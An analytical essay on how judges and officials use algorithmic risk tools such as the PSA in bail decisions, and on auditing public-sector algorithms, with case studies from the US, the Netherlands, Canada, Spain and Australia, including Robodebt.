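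The 53% reported by Bechtel and colleagues measures how often judges agreed with staff, although the paper presents it as adherence to the PSA and its matrix. A judge who released a low-scoring defendant against staff advice counts as departing from the recommendation, even if she ordered exactly the conditions in the matrix.

Judges detained fewer defendants than staff recommended, but the gap between racial groups stayed at 14 percentage points. Staff recommended detention for 80% of Black, Indigenous and other defendants of colour and 66% of white defendants. Judges detained 42% and 28% respectively. These figures do not adjust for charges or criminal records, so they don't show how much of the gap was unfair.

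Judges released some people whom staff had wanted to detain. Among released people whose cases had closed, 17% of this group were arrested again, compared with 7% of the others. Once the researchers accounted for PSA scores, age and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so staff may have known little that the scores did not capture. Detaining everyone in the first group would have jailed nearly five people who were not arrested again for each one who was. Officials cannot determine from the PSA whether that would be worthwhile.

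### The Dane County trial

None of this shows what the judges would have done without a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tests this using 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half, the judge saw the PSA scores and a recommendation that a fixed local formula derived from them. In the rest, the same judge decided without either. The judge chose between cash bail, which a defendant must deposit to get out, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

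The judge's decisions matched the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in nearly 70% of all cases. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so its influence was smaller than the agreement rate might suggest. The judge would have agreed with about two-thirds of the recommendations without seeing them.

It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would commit no new offence on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but it should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 500 of these people without the PSA and 530 with it, the number who get cash bail needlessly falls from 250 to 220. The reduction would still be 30 if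 the unknown number were 700 or 800. Researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, which is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made the judge slightly more likely to agree with its recommendation but did not significantly change how often the judge made either kind of mistake.

They also estimated how the PSA would have performed alone. No group of cases was decided that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but even the best result in that range for needless cash bail was worse than the judge's record. The judge was clearly the better choice if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence (a threshold of 0.64). The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting they tried. Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed, was also harsher than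 the judge when given the same facts.

This result partly reflects local policy, because "the PSA alone" means the scores plus the local formula that turned them into cash bail. A more lenient formula would have imposed less cash bail. The trial is therefore evidence against this combination of scores and formula, and weaker evidence against the scores themselves.

The evidence is also limited to one county and to interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and the researchers describe the results as an illustration of their method. Some defendants paid the cash bail and went home, so the outcome measured is not detention. Still, this is much better evidence than an adherence rate, and other courts could copy the design and still leave the final decision to the judge.

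### What happened when Kentucky added a default

In Dane County, the judge saw the scores and the recommendation together. A change in Kentucky makes it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores. The state used its own checklist, which gave defendants up to 24 points and sorted them into low, moderate and high risk. Pretrial officers could tell judges the risk level over the phone. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but the scores were still calculated the same way. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

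Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the change. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After accounting for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among cases near the threshold.

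Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a released defendant commits an offence, the judge can say she followed the legislature's advice. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set the policy. Either way, the recommendation changed decisions without giving judges any new information about the defendant. Albright cites a similar finding by Hausman (2024) that release rates halved after the US immigration tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

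The legislature's threshold was also a large change of policy. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Recommending such release only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Lawmakers instead recommended it for scores below 14, which Albright calls a "normative decision". Elected lawmakers made this choice in a public statute, which is much better than leaving it to a pretrial office's habits.

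The effect on who was in jail was smaller. Megan Stevenson, the first researcher to study the 2011 law, examined the whole package of changes. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before the reform and 67% after it. Presumably, many of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. Judges seem to have drifted back towards their old habits, so a default may need continuing attention to keep working.

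### Stricter judges in New Jersey

When judges in the southeastern county departed from recommendations, they mostly did so to release people. The pattern looks different in New Jersey, which also uses the PSA. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 detention hearings in one courtroom. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and they detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including some whom the PSA rated as lower risk. They were more likely to depart when there were signs of danger, such as several alleged offences. Detention hearings probably involve the more worrying cases, so those in one courtroom cannot represent all the state's bail decisions.

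*From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, a study of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts, suggests that prosecutors drive some of these departures. Prosecutors asked to depart from the guidelines in 16% of cases, and judges granted most of those requests, increasing supervision. In 39% of cases, the researchers saw at least one sign that the judge had reviewed the case less fully than the state's procedures require. A judge who overrides the PSA at a prosecutor's request is acting independently of the tool but may not have thought much about the case herself.

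Ahmadirouzbahani (2025), in *Judicial Reasonings & Decision-Making*, found significant differences between two New Jersey counties in how judges explained their departures. A defendant's prospects may therefore depend on the county even when the state supplies the same tool and guidelines.

### Independent judges and better decisions

The evidence so far suggests that American judges remain largely independent of these tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override recommendations, that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little sign that judges rely on them too much. These findings contrast with laboratory research on automation bias. They may not apply to a housing office, because judges have more status than most benefits officials and hear from lawyers on both sides.

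Judges may also overestimate how much the tools guide them. Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey covering 30 places that use the PSA, in which 80% of judges said it always or often informed their release decisions. But in Dane County, the PSA changed the judge's agreement with its recommendations by only 5.6 points.

The evidence conflicts on whether this independence improves decisions. In Dane County, the judge alone imposed less needless cash bail than the PSA would have, but the trial produced no evidence that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to reject. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a more advanced model on bail cases. In their simulations, the model could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42%, or crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 25%. The judges had released defendants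 with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% predicted risk.

Both findings can be right. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a stronger model in a different place and simulated its decisions. A judge can be better than a simple checklist with a harsh local formula and still be worse than a good model with a sensible threshold. The value of her overrides depends on the recommendations she overrides, as the error formula implies.

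Whether overriding the algorithm improves bail decisions also depends on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), in which a subset did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating features. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A court could use such results to tell its judges which kinds of override have worked. This would probably help more than urging them all to follow the tool or all to rely on their own judgment.

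Outside pressure can also affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rates of missed court dates and rearrests changed little. The judges' legal power had not changed, but a bad release had become riskier for them personally.

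### A policy team that reviews its own matrix

In APPR's scheme, the team that writes the matrix also reviews how well it works. This review is not an audit, because the team is assessing a rule it chose, and its members include the judges who decide the cases and the staff who score them.

The team has some advantages over an ordinary internal review. It includes both defence lawyers, who want to find needless supervision, and prosecutors, who want to find missed risks. The members know the local courts and can change the matrix as soon as they see a problem. In the southeastern county, a team that compared staff recommendations with its own matrix would have noticed the 6,619 recommendations to detain almost at once. But if the finding embarrassed the pretrial office, the office's representatives would help decide how to respond and whether to tell anyone.

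The team would also find it hard to recognise needless supervision. If 90% of the people under intensive supervision attend court, the supervision may be working, or most of them might have attended anyway. APPR sensibly suggests that teams consider lighter conditions where success rates are high. But to learn whether the supervision is needed, the team would have to try lighter conditions on some defendants and compare the results. Ideally, it would choose those defendants at random, as the Dane County researchers did with the scores.

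A court that reviews itself may also choose a test that is easy to pass. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that defendants with higher PSA scores had higher failure rates and calls this an indication that the tool is "working appropriately". The comparison is worth making, because a score that failed it would be useless, but it tests only the score. The PSA would pass even if the matrix assigned everyone to intensive supervision or judges never looked at the score.

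## Audit: independent of whom, and able to do what

The New Jersey Judiciary's test of its bail score was not an audit, because the courts run the system themselves and the test covered only one part of it. Agencies have other checks that people sometimes call audits, but these checks serve different purposes.

A tribunal reviews individual cases. An appeal by one of the 260 housing claimants whose payments officials wrongly stopped can restore her payments, but the tribunal learns nothing about the other 259. Monitoring is the office's own regular measurement, such as a weekly count of flags and overrides. It can catch a sudden change within days, though managers may prefer not to share the results. A public register lists the systems an agency uses, usually in the agency's own words.

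An impact assessment is done before the system has affected anyone. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Public bodies must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the regulator of the results. For benefits systems, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's rules on human oversight.

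This makes an agency think about harm while it can still change its plans. But it is a forecast, usually made by a body that wants to use the system. The housing office could have predicted in good faith that its officials would catch most wrong flags, and only an audit would have shown that they caught 140 out of 400.

### Independence and power

An auditor's independence depends on who appoints her, who pays her, who can dismiss her and who controls publication. Her power depends on whether she can obtain the data, the code and the records of decisions, and on what happens after a bad finding. The table shows the usual arrangement, though details vary between countries.

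| Auditor | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss | Who controls publication | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit unit | The agency | The agency | Most of what the agency holds | Managers decide whether to act |
| Auditor hired by a supplier or user | The client | The client, unless a law requires publication | What the client provides | The client may fix the system or hire someone else |
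| National audit office | The state, with strong protection from dismissal | The office | Legal right to agency records, often weaker rights to a supplier's code | Parliament can question ministers |
| Data protection authority in the EU | The state, with legal protection from dismissal | The authority | Legal right to personal data and the systems that process it | It can order changes or a ban, and in many countries fine the agency |
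| Ombudsman | Parliament or government, usually for a fixed term | Usually the ombudsman | Legal right to files, mainly those behind complaints | It recommends a remedy |
| Outside researchers | A university or funder | The researchers, subject to any agreement | What the agency shares or the law makes public | Publicity |

The data protection authority has the strongest powers, but it can enforce only data protection law, so a threshold that sends 1,400 innocent people to investigation might not break any rule it can apply. Its power to ban a system helps only after somebody has found the problem. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch authority was still warning of widespread "ill-considered" government algorithms that discriminate.

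An ombudsman gets valuable information from people a system has hurt, but those who complain are not a random sample. Some Australians want their Ombudsman to audit automated decisions as well as handle complaints, although its 2017 report on Robodebt did not end that scheme.

Auditors' remits can also leave gaps. In answers to parliament, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) explained who checks UWV and SVB, two Dutch benefits bodies. Outside accountants check the figures in the bodies' accounts but not whether the benefits were lawful. Internal audit units check the boards' statements about lawfulness. For benefits funded by social insurance contributions, the court named no outside auditor who checks lawfulness directly.

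### The Dutch audits

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote a set of basic requirements for government algorithms because the government had none. It consulted many public bodies, and *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for national audit offices, reports that the court also tested whether the framework was useful. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use. The court chose them for their effect on the public and their risk, and included both simple and complex ones from different fields. Its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, explains that simple algorithms can affect people as much as complex ones.

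The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine met every basic requirement. These three decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments. Few of the problems with the other six were in the model itself. All six responsible bodies had weak control over who could access the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias.

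An auditor who tested only the models would have missed most of these problems. The office had picked risky algorithms, so the results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The office sent its report to both houses of parliament on the day of publication. The minister responsible for digitisation acted immediately, but the office called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It could not order either body to change anything, so it said the responsible minister should ask them to. It also warned that dropping an algorithm has drawbacks. When SVB stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

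Later audits have been narrower. The interior ministry's letter *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) says the office examines three algorithms a year. In the 2026 round, it looked at how customs officers choose shipments of military and dual-use goods to inspect. The Algemene Rekenkamer's report on the finance ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2026), describes thousands of risk profiles covering all kinds of goods. Customs staff choose the indicators themselves, and a match normally leads to an inspection.

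Nobody could show how well the profiles for these goods worked. Some of the profiles the auditors examined had matched one shipment or none in 2024. Although the profiles are simple programs, a wrong setting made another almost useless: all but one of its matches came from an incorrect profile, and the remaining match turned up nothing. Customs had a procedure for evaluating profiles by what inspections found, but in practice mainly counted matches and inspections.

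In the same round, the office examined iTrechter, which police use to compare data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, with profiles of criminal behaviour. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reports that the police controlled most of the 48 tested risks well or partly. A prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. Officers choose which matches to follow up, and can use their powers only if there is further suspicious behaviour. This separates the recommendation, the rule and the review fairly well.

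However, the motorway team in the study did not record what happened after a match. The auditors had a secure position and good access, but without those records they could not work out how many matches officers followed up, or how many of those led to anything. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the office told members of parliament that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking feature puts one group at a disadvantage. About half of the profiles the office examined contained no explicit explanation of why the personal data was needed.

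The Algemene Rekenkamer can audit only a small share of the AI systems that government uses. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, it asked 70 public organisations what AI they used. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that they listed 433 systems, 120 of them in regular use. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433, and only 5% were in the public register. At three algorithms a year, the office would need 40 years to examine the 120 in regular use.

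### Canada's register

A register is much cheaper than an audit, and Canada's, published in November 2025, is far more complete than the Dutch one was in 2024. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in the Canadian register, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Each entry has fields for who built the system, who uses it, what it can do, what data it draws on and what results the agency expects.

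The entries contain much less about the people who work with the systems. Das and colleagues found that they rarely specify how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Many don't mention that the system could be wrong, and almost a quarter don't specify their data practices. One system verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers "when certain criteria are met". Those criteria are the policy rule, but a reader cannot judge them from that phrase. Another system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. An auditor would want to know which details it leaves out and whether officers ever look for them.

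Das and colleagues studied only what the register contains, so they could have missed good staff training that an agency didn't mention there. They also interpreted the entries without measuring how often different coders agreed. Some of the missing information may not matter much, since 86% of the systems are for internal use. For example, there is little reason to publish an account of an official's discretion for a tool that transcribes meetings.

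One criticism of registers is that they can turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". That seems a little harsh, because a register can tell auditors about systems they would otherwise not know to examine. But the agencies describe their own systems, and better forms would not solve that. If Canada added a field for the adherence rate, somebody would still have to check the number the agency reported.

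### Following candidates through a Barcelona job agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses a supplier's platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) traced about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. The process has seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. The platform searches its database and returns some profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides.

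Galdón-Clavell compared groups by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under US guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, though EU law has no such threshold. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the overall result looked fair, but the shortlists looked different.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
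|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but nobody records whether they do.

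The audit could not establish what caused these differences. The supplier kept its matching method secret from the agency and the auditor. Analysts did not record their search terms or reasons, and the data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience. Women's lower rates could have come from the pool of applicants, the platform or the analysts, and each cause would need a different remedy.

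The shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate roughly halved. An audit in either year alone would have been misleading. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous evaluation alongside audits. Her firm, Eticas, does this kind of work and could profit from the recommendation, but her data support it.

An EU research project funded the audit, so the auditor did not depend on the agency for money. But the funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness, which left out privacy and reliability. The auditor also needed the agency to cooperate, and an agency that expected a bad result could have refused.

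### When the audited party pays

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires audits but leaves the audited party to commission them. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote have had to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), cited by Galdón-Clavell, checked 391 employers and found that only 5% had posted an audit report. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

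A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool. Most of the published audits may be honest accounts of tools that treat groups fairly. But the same 96% would appear if employers with bad results stopped using the tool or did not publish those results. Nobody can tell from the published reports which explanation is correct, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to reassure applicants.

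The law is also narrow, requiring an audit of the tool but not of the search terms, the shortlists or the people who make them. Galdón-Clavell argues that Barcelona Activa would have passed an audit of this kind on its overall figures.

### Auditing the rule and the officials

An audit of the model can also miss unfairness that appears only after officials have acted. Suppose, as before, that officials at the first housing office overrode recommendations more often in one neighbourhood than in another, but the model was equally accurate in both.

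| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged claims that were correct | 200 | 200 |
| Recommendations overridden | 105 | 45 |
| Correct claims on which officials stopped payment | 100 | 160 |

The model treats the two neighbourhoods identically, so an auditor who tested only the model would find no difference between them. But among flagged claimants whose claims were correct, those in B were 60% more likely to lose their payment than those in the other neighbourhood. The auditor can see this only if she has each official's decision and reinvestigates the claims.

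An auditor who examines only the model can also miss changes to the policy rule. If managers lowered the threshold from 70 to 60 to meet a savings target, the model and its test results would stay the same, but officials would have more files to read and less time for each, and more innocent people would face investigation. The auditor therefore needs the history of the threshold, including when each change was made and who approved it.

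### How many cases to check

An auditor does not need to reinvestigate everything. If a share p of decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong and she wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. She needs

0.98^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98), which is about 148.3, so she needs 149 cases. The size of the caseload hardly matters, and 149 would be enough for the housing office's 10,000 claims or South Africa's 15 million grant applicants. At an hour per case, the work would take one person about four weeks.

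Finding one error shows only that errors happen. If the error rate is 2%, an auditor who checks 149 cases would expect to find about three errors, but finding three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. To estimate a 2% rate to within half a percentage point, she would need about 3,000 cases.

A random sample can also miss errors that affect a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the caseload, a sample of 149 cases will include about seven of its members. Even if one in five decisions about this group were wrong, there would be a 21% chance that all seven sampled decisions were right. An auditor who is worried about a particular group should draw a separate sample from it.

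The calculation assumes that she recognises every wrong decision she reviews. If the files are so thin that she notices only half of the wrong decisions, she needs 299 cases to have the same chance of finding one. Good records therefore reduce the number of cases she needs to review, as well as making the audit more informative.

### Caputo's deference to audit

An agency that expects embarrassing results has little reason to pay for even four weeks of work. Caputo proposes that courts reward agencies for auditing. American courts have often deferred to agencies on technical questions, accepting an agency's expert judgement if it was reasonable. For decisions that rely on AI, he would have courts check instead whether the agency has audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He calls this "deference to audit".

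He would also extend the official record that courts review. A "Model and System Dossier" would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each system an agency used in an action. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify which updates effectively amend the rule a system applies and so require the agency to follow a formal process first.

The existing process can be very slow. Caputo notes that changing one number, the American air quality standard for fine particles, took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. In the housing office, a manager could change 70 to 60 in an afternoon without telling anyone. A good trigger would need to avoid both extremes.

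An agency could test whether a change is material by running the old and new versions on the same past claims. Suppose each version flags 600 claims, but only 450 are the same. A manager watching the monthly totals would notice nothing, yet 150 households would be newly under suspicion and another 150 no longer would be. The agency could set a limit in advance on how many outcomes may change before an update needs approval. The same test would work for a new threshold.

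Caputo expects his scheme to reduce the overall burden on agencies, because they could often reuse one evaluation across many decisions. That is plausible for a system that handles millions of similar claims. The scheme also improves on the duty of inquiry that Huq finds in English law, since an agency would benefit from a thorough audit even before anyone sued.

But the reward also gives agencies a reason to seek audits that are easy to pass. If an agency could choose and pay the auditor, define the test and publish only the results it liked, a court might defer to something like the New York reports. Deference should therefore depend on the auditor's independence as well as the quality of the statistics. A good audit also should not defeat an individual appeal. A system that is right 98% of the time makes the wrong decision for 200 of every 10,000 people, and each of them still needs someone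 to look at their case.

### Federal auditors after Trump v. Slaughter

Independent auditors within the US government may now be harder to protect from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will dismissal.

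Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand by concentrating responsibility in one elected person. He agrees that accountability had eroded but thinks the Supreme Court is sacrificing expertise to restore it. Voters may now know more easily whom to blame for a bad system, but someone still has to discover that it is bad, and an auditor whom the President can dismiss risks their job by reporting it.

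The ruling changes less for inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from inside, because most already had little protection from dismissal. The President could already dismiss those he appoints if he gave Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without that notice. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them, partly because the President could then give notice and dismiss them again.

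At many smaller agencies, the agency head appoints the inspector general. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court left open whether the President can directly remove "inferior officers", the legal term for officials who answer to a superior below the President. It also raises the question of whether Congress can still set conditions for removing them.

Inspectors general could argue that they examine the government and do not exercise the President's power over the public. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's statement that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". But his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, and inspectors general can demand documents from private companies. The argument is reasonable, but it is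 weak protection for an inspector general about to publish a critical report.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is in a stronger position because it works for Congress. The President nominates its head, the Comptroller General, for a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove them. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, the majority in *Slaughter* wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". That seems to describe GAO, though the justices did not rule on GAO itself.

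GAO's independence comes with a limit on its power. It can demand records and publish what it finds, but it cannot order an agency to switch a system off, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove cannot execute the laws. GAO would also have to choose carefully which of the 445 high-impact uses to audit, much as the Dutch office does.

Congress could rely less on protecting individual auditors by requiring every agency to keep records of officials' decisions, have outsiders reinvestigate a random sample of the decisions each year and publish the results. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general rules about how agencies carry out their work. A President could still dismiss an inspector general, but a missing report would be easy to notice. A court applying Caputo's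 standard could then refuse to defer to an agency that had skipped the reinvestigation.

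## Public systems in which the roles merged

An agency can fill all four roles on paper while one of them replaces the others in practice. This happened in benefits systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and it may be happening in an American health programme that began in January 2026. But some of the harm came from harsh or unlawful rules rather than from merged roles, and officials can still apply a harsh rule faithfully when the roles are separate.

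Harm came from the rule, rather than from poor oversight, if it would still have happened under the same rule with an independent official reviewing each case and an auditor checking the results. The official would need the facts, the time and the authority to decide.

### Averaged incomes in Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the Australian government's attempt, from 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Benefits depend on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared each person's annual figure with the income they had reported. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

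Suppose a student earns $20,800 between July and December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $800 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150, she seems to owe $325 for each of those fortnights, or $4,225 in all, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging works for people with constant pay, but many people claim benefits because their pay varies.

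The mismatch was reasonable as a flag for further checks, and DHS staff had long used it that way. They asked the person or her employer for payslips and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The online system that began in 2016 handled about 20,000 a week, largely because DHS left recipients to find the payslips, sometimes from six years earlier. Anyone who could not find them, or who missed the letter, could be given a debt that no official had checked. The system's recommendation had become the decision, and the accused person was the closest thing to a reviewer. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each.

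Government lawyers had seen the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, DHS outlined the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, took its own legal advice and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that Social Services told DHS at the time. DHS heard early in 2015 that the law would have to change, but the proposal to cabinet stated that no change was necessary. Having two departments did not help, because neither had to publish the advice or stop work on the scheme until it had a good answer to the legal objection.

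The outside checks were no more effective. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging. DHS could accept each decision and keep using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people could see that it was repeatedly rejecting the method.

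The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal basis, and the resulting report did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited that report to defend the scheme. The commission was also highly critical of the Ombudsman's office, according to the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). That criticism seems fair, because an overseer who doubts a method can get its own legal opinion. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme until November 2019.

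The test is harder to apply here because the program's rule differed from the law. The law required DHS to use the student's actual fortnightly income, and an official who checked her payslips would have found no debt. But the program allowed DHS to use the average, so an official who followed its rule conscientiously would have sent her the same bill for $4,225. Restoring the staff checks would therefore have prevented much of the harm only if staff had been free to reject the average. Stopping the whole scheme required somebody with the power to act on the legal advice of November 2014. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions. Such a body would need that legal advice too.

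### When Australia changed the law but not the program

The system behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept applying a rule after Parliament had replaced it with a better one. Australia introduced the framework in 2018 to make jobseekers meet requirements such as applying for work and attending appointments. People who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse collect demerit points and can eventually lose their payments. Officials originally had to cut or cancel payments for persistent failures, but from April 2022 the law required them to consider the person's circumstances first.

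According to Information Age, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system still cancelled benefits as soon as an officer recorded a failure. AAP reports that 964 people lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) mentions another 45 automated cancellations under a different section of the Act, which would explain Information Age's total of 1,009.

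In these cases, an official recorded that a jobseeker had failed to do what the framework required. Parliament had added a second question, whether he should lose his income for it, but nobody asked it. Because an official took part, an outside observer could easily have concluded that a human was making the decision.

InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that DEWR, the department responsible for employment, had also failed to develop a legally required safeguard for automated technology. *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025), from the welfare body ACOSS, puts the delay at three years and adds that the government was slow to act on advice that the cancellations were unlawful. DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman's office about the main group of cancellations on 27 November 2024, about four months after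 the last of them.

Caputo's proposed trigger, which would require a formal process when an agency materially changes a model, would have missed this failure because the program stayed the same when the law changed. An agency therefore also needs a trigger for changes in the law. Whenever a legislature amends a rule, someone should run old cases through the program and check that the results change as the amendment requires. A handful of test cases in April 2022 would probably have been enough to reveal the failure.

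Merging the roles made the cancellations unlawful, since the rule that Parliament had passed was sound. The merger may not have caused every loss of income, because an official who considered the circumstances would still have cancelled some payments. ACOSS objects to the framework itself and wants the government to stop using it. If the penalties are too harsh, a careful official would reduce the harm but not end it.

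DEWR accepted all the recommendations. In December 2025 the Ombudsman followed up with *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, which examines how the agencies remedied the cancellations and how they oversee decisions by employment service providers. Those providers are outside organisations, so the official who considers a jobseeker's circumstances may depend on a record made by a provider's employee.

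### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of families, often wrongly and often in amounts that ruined them. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for a manual check. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

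Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked these files received no information about why the model had given them a high score. An official knew that an applicant was suspect but not what to look for. If she had seen that nationality had raised the score, she could have discounted it or complained. Without that information, she could only search the file for something wrong, and applications with many documents often have something wrong in them.

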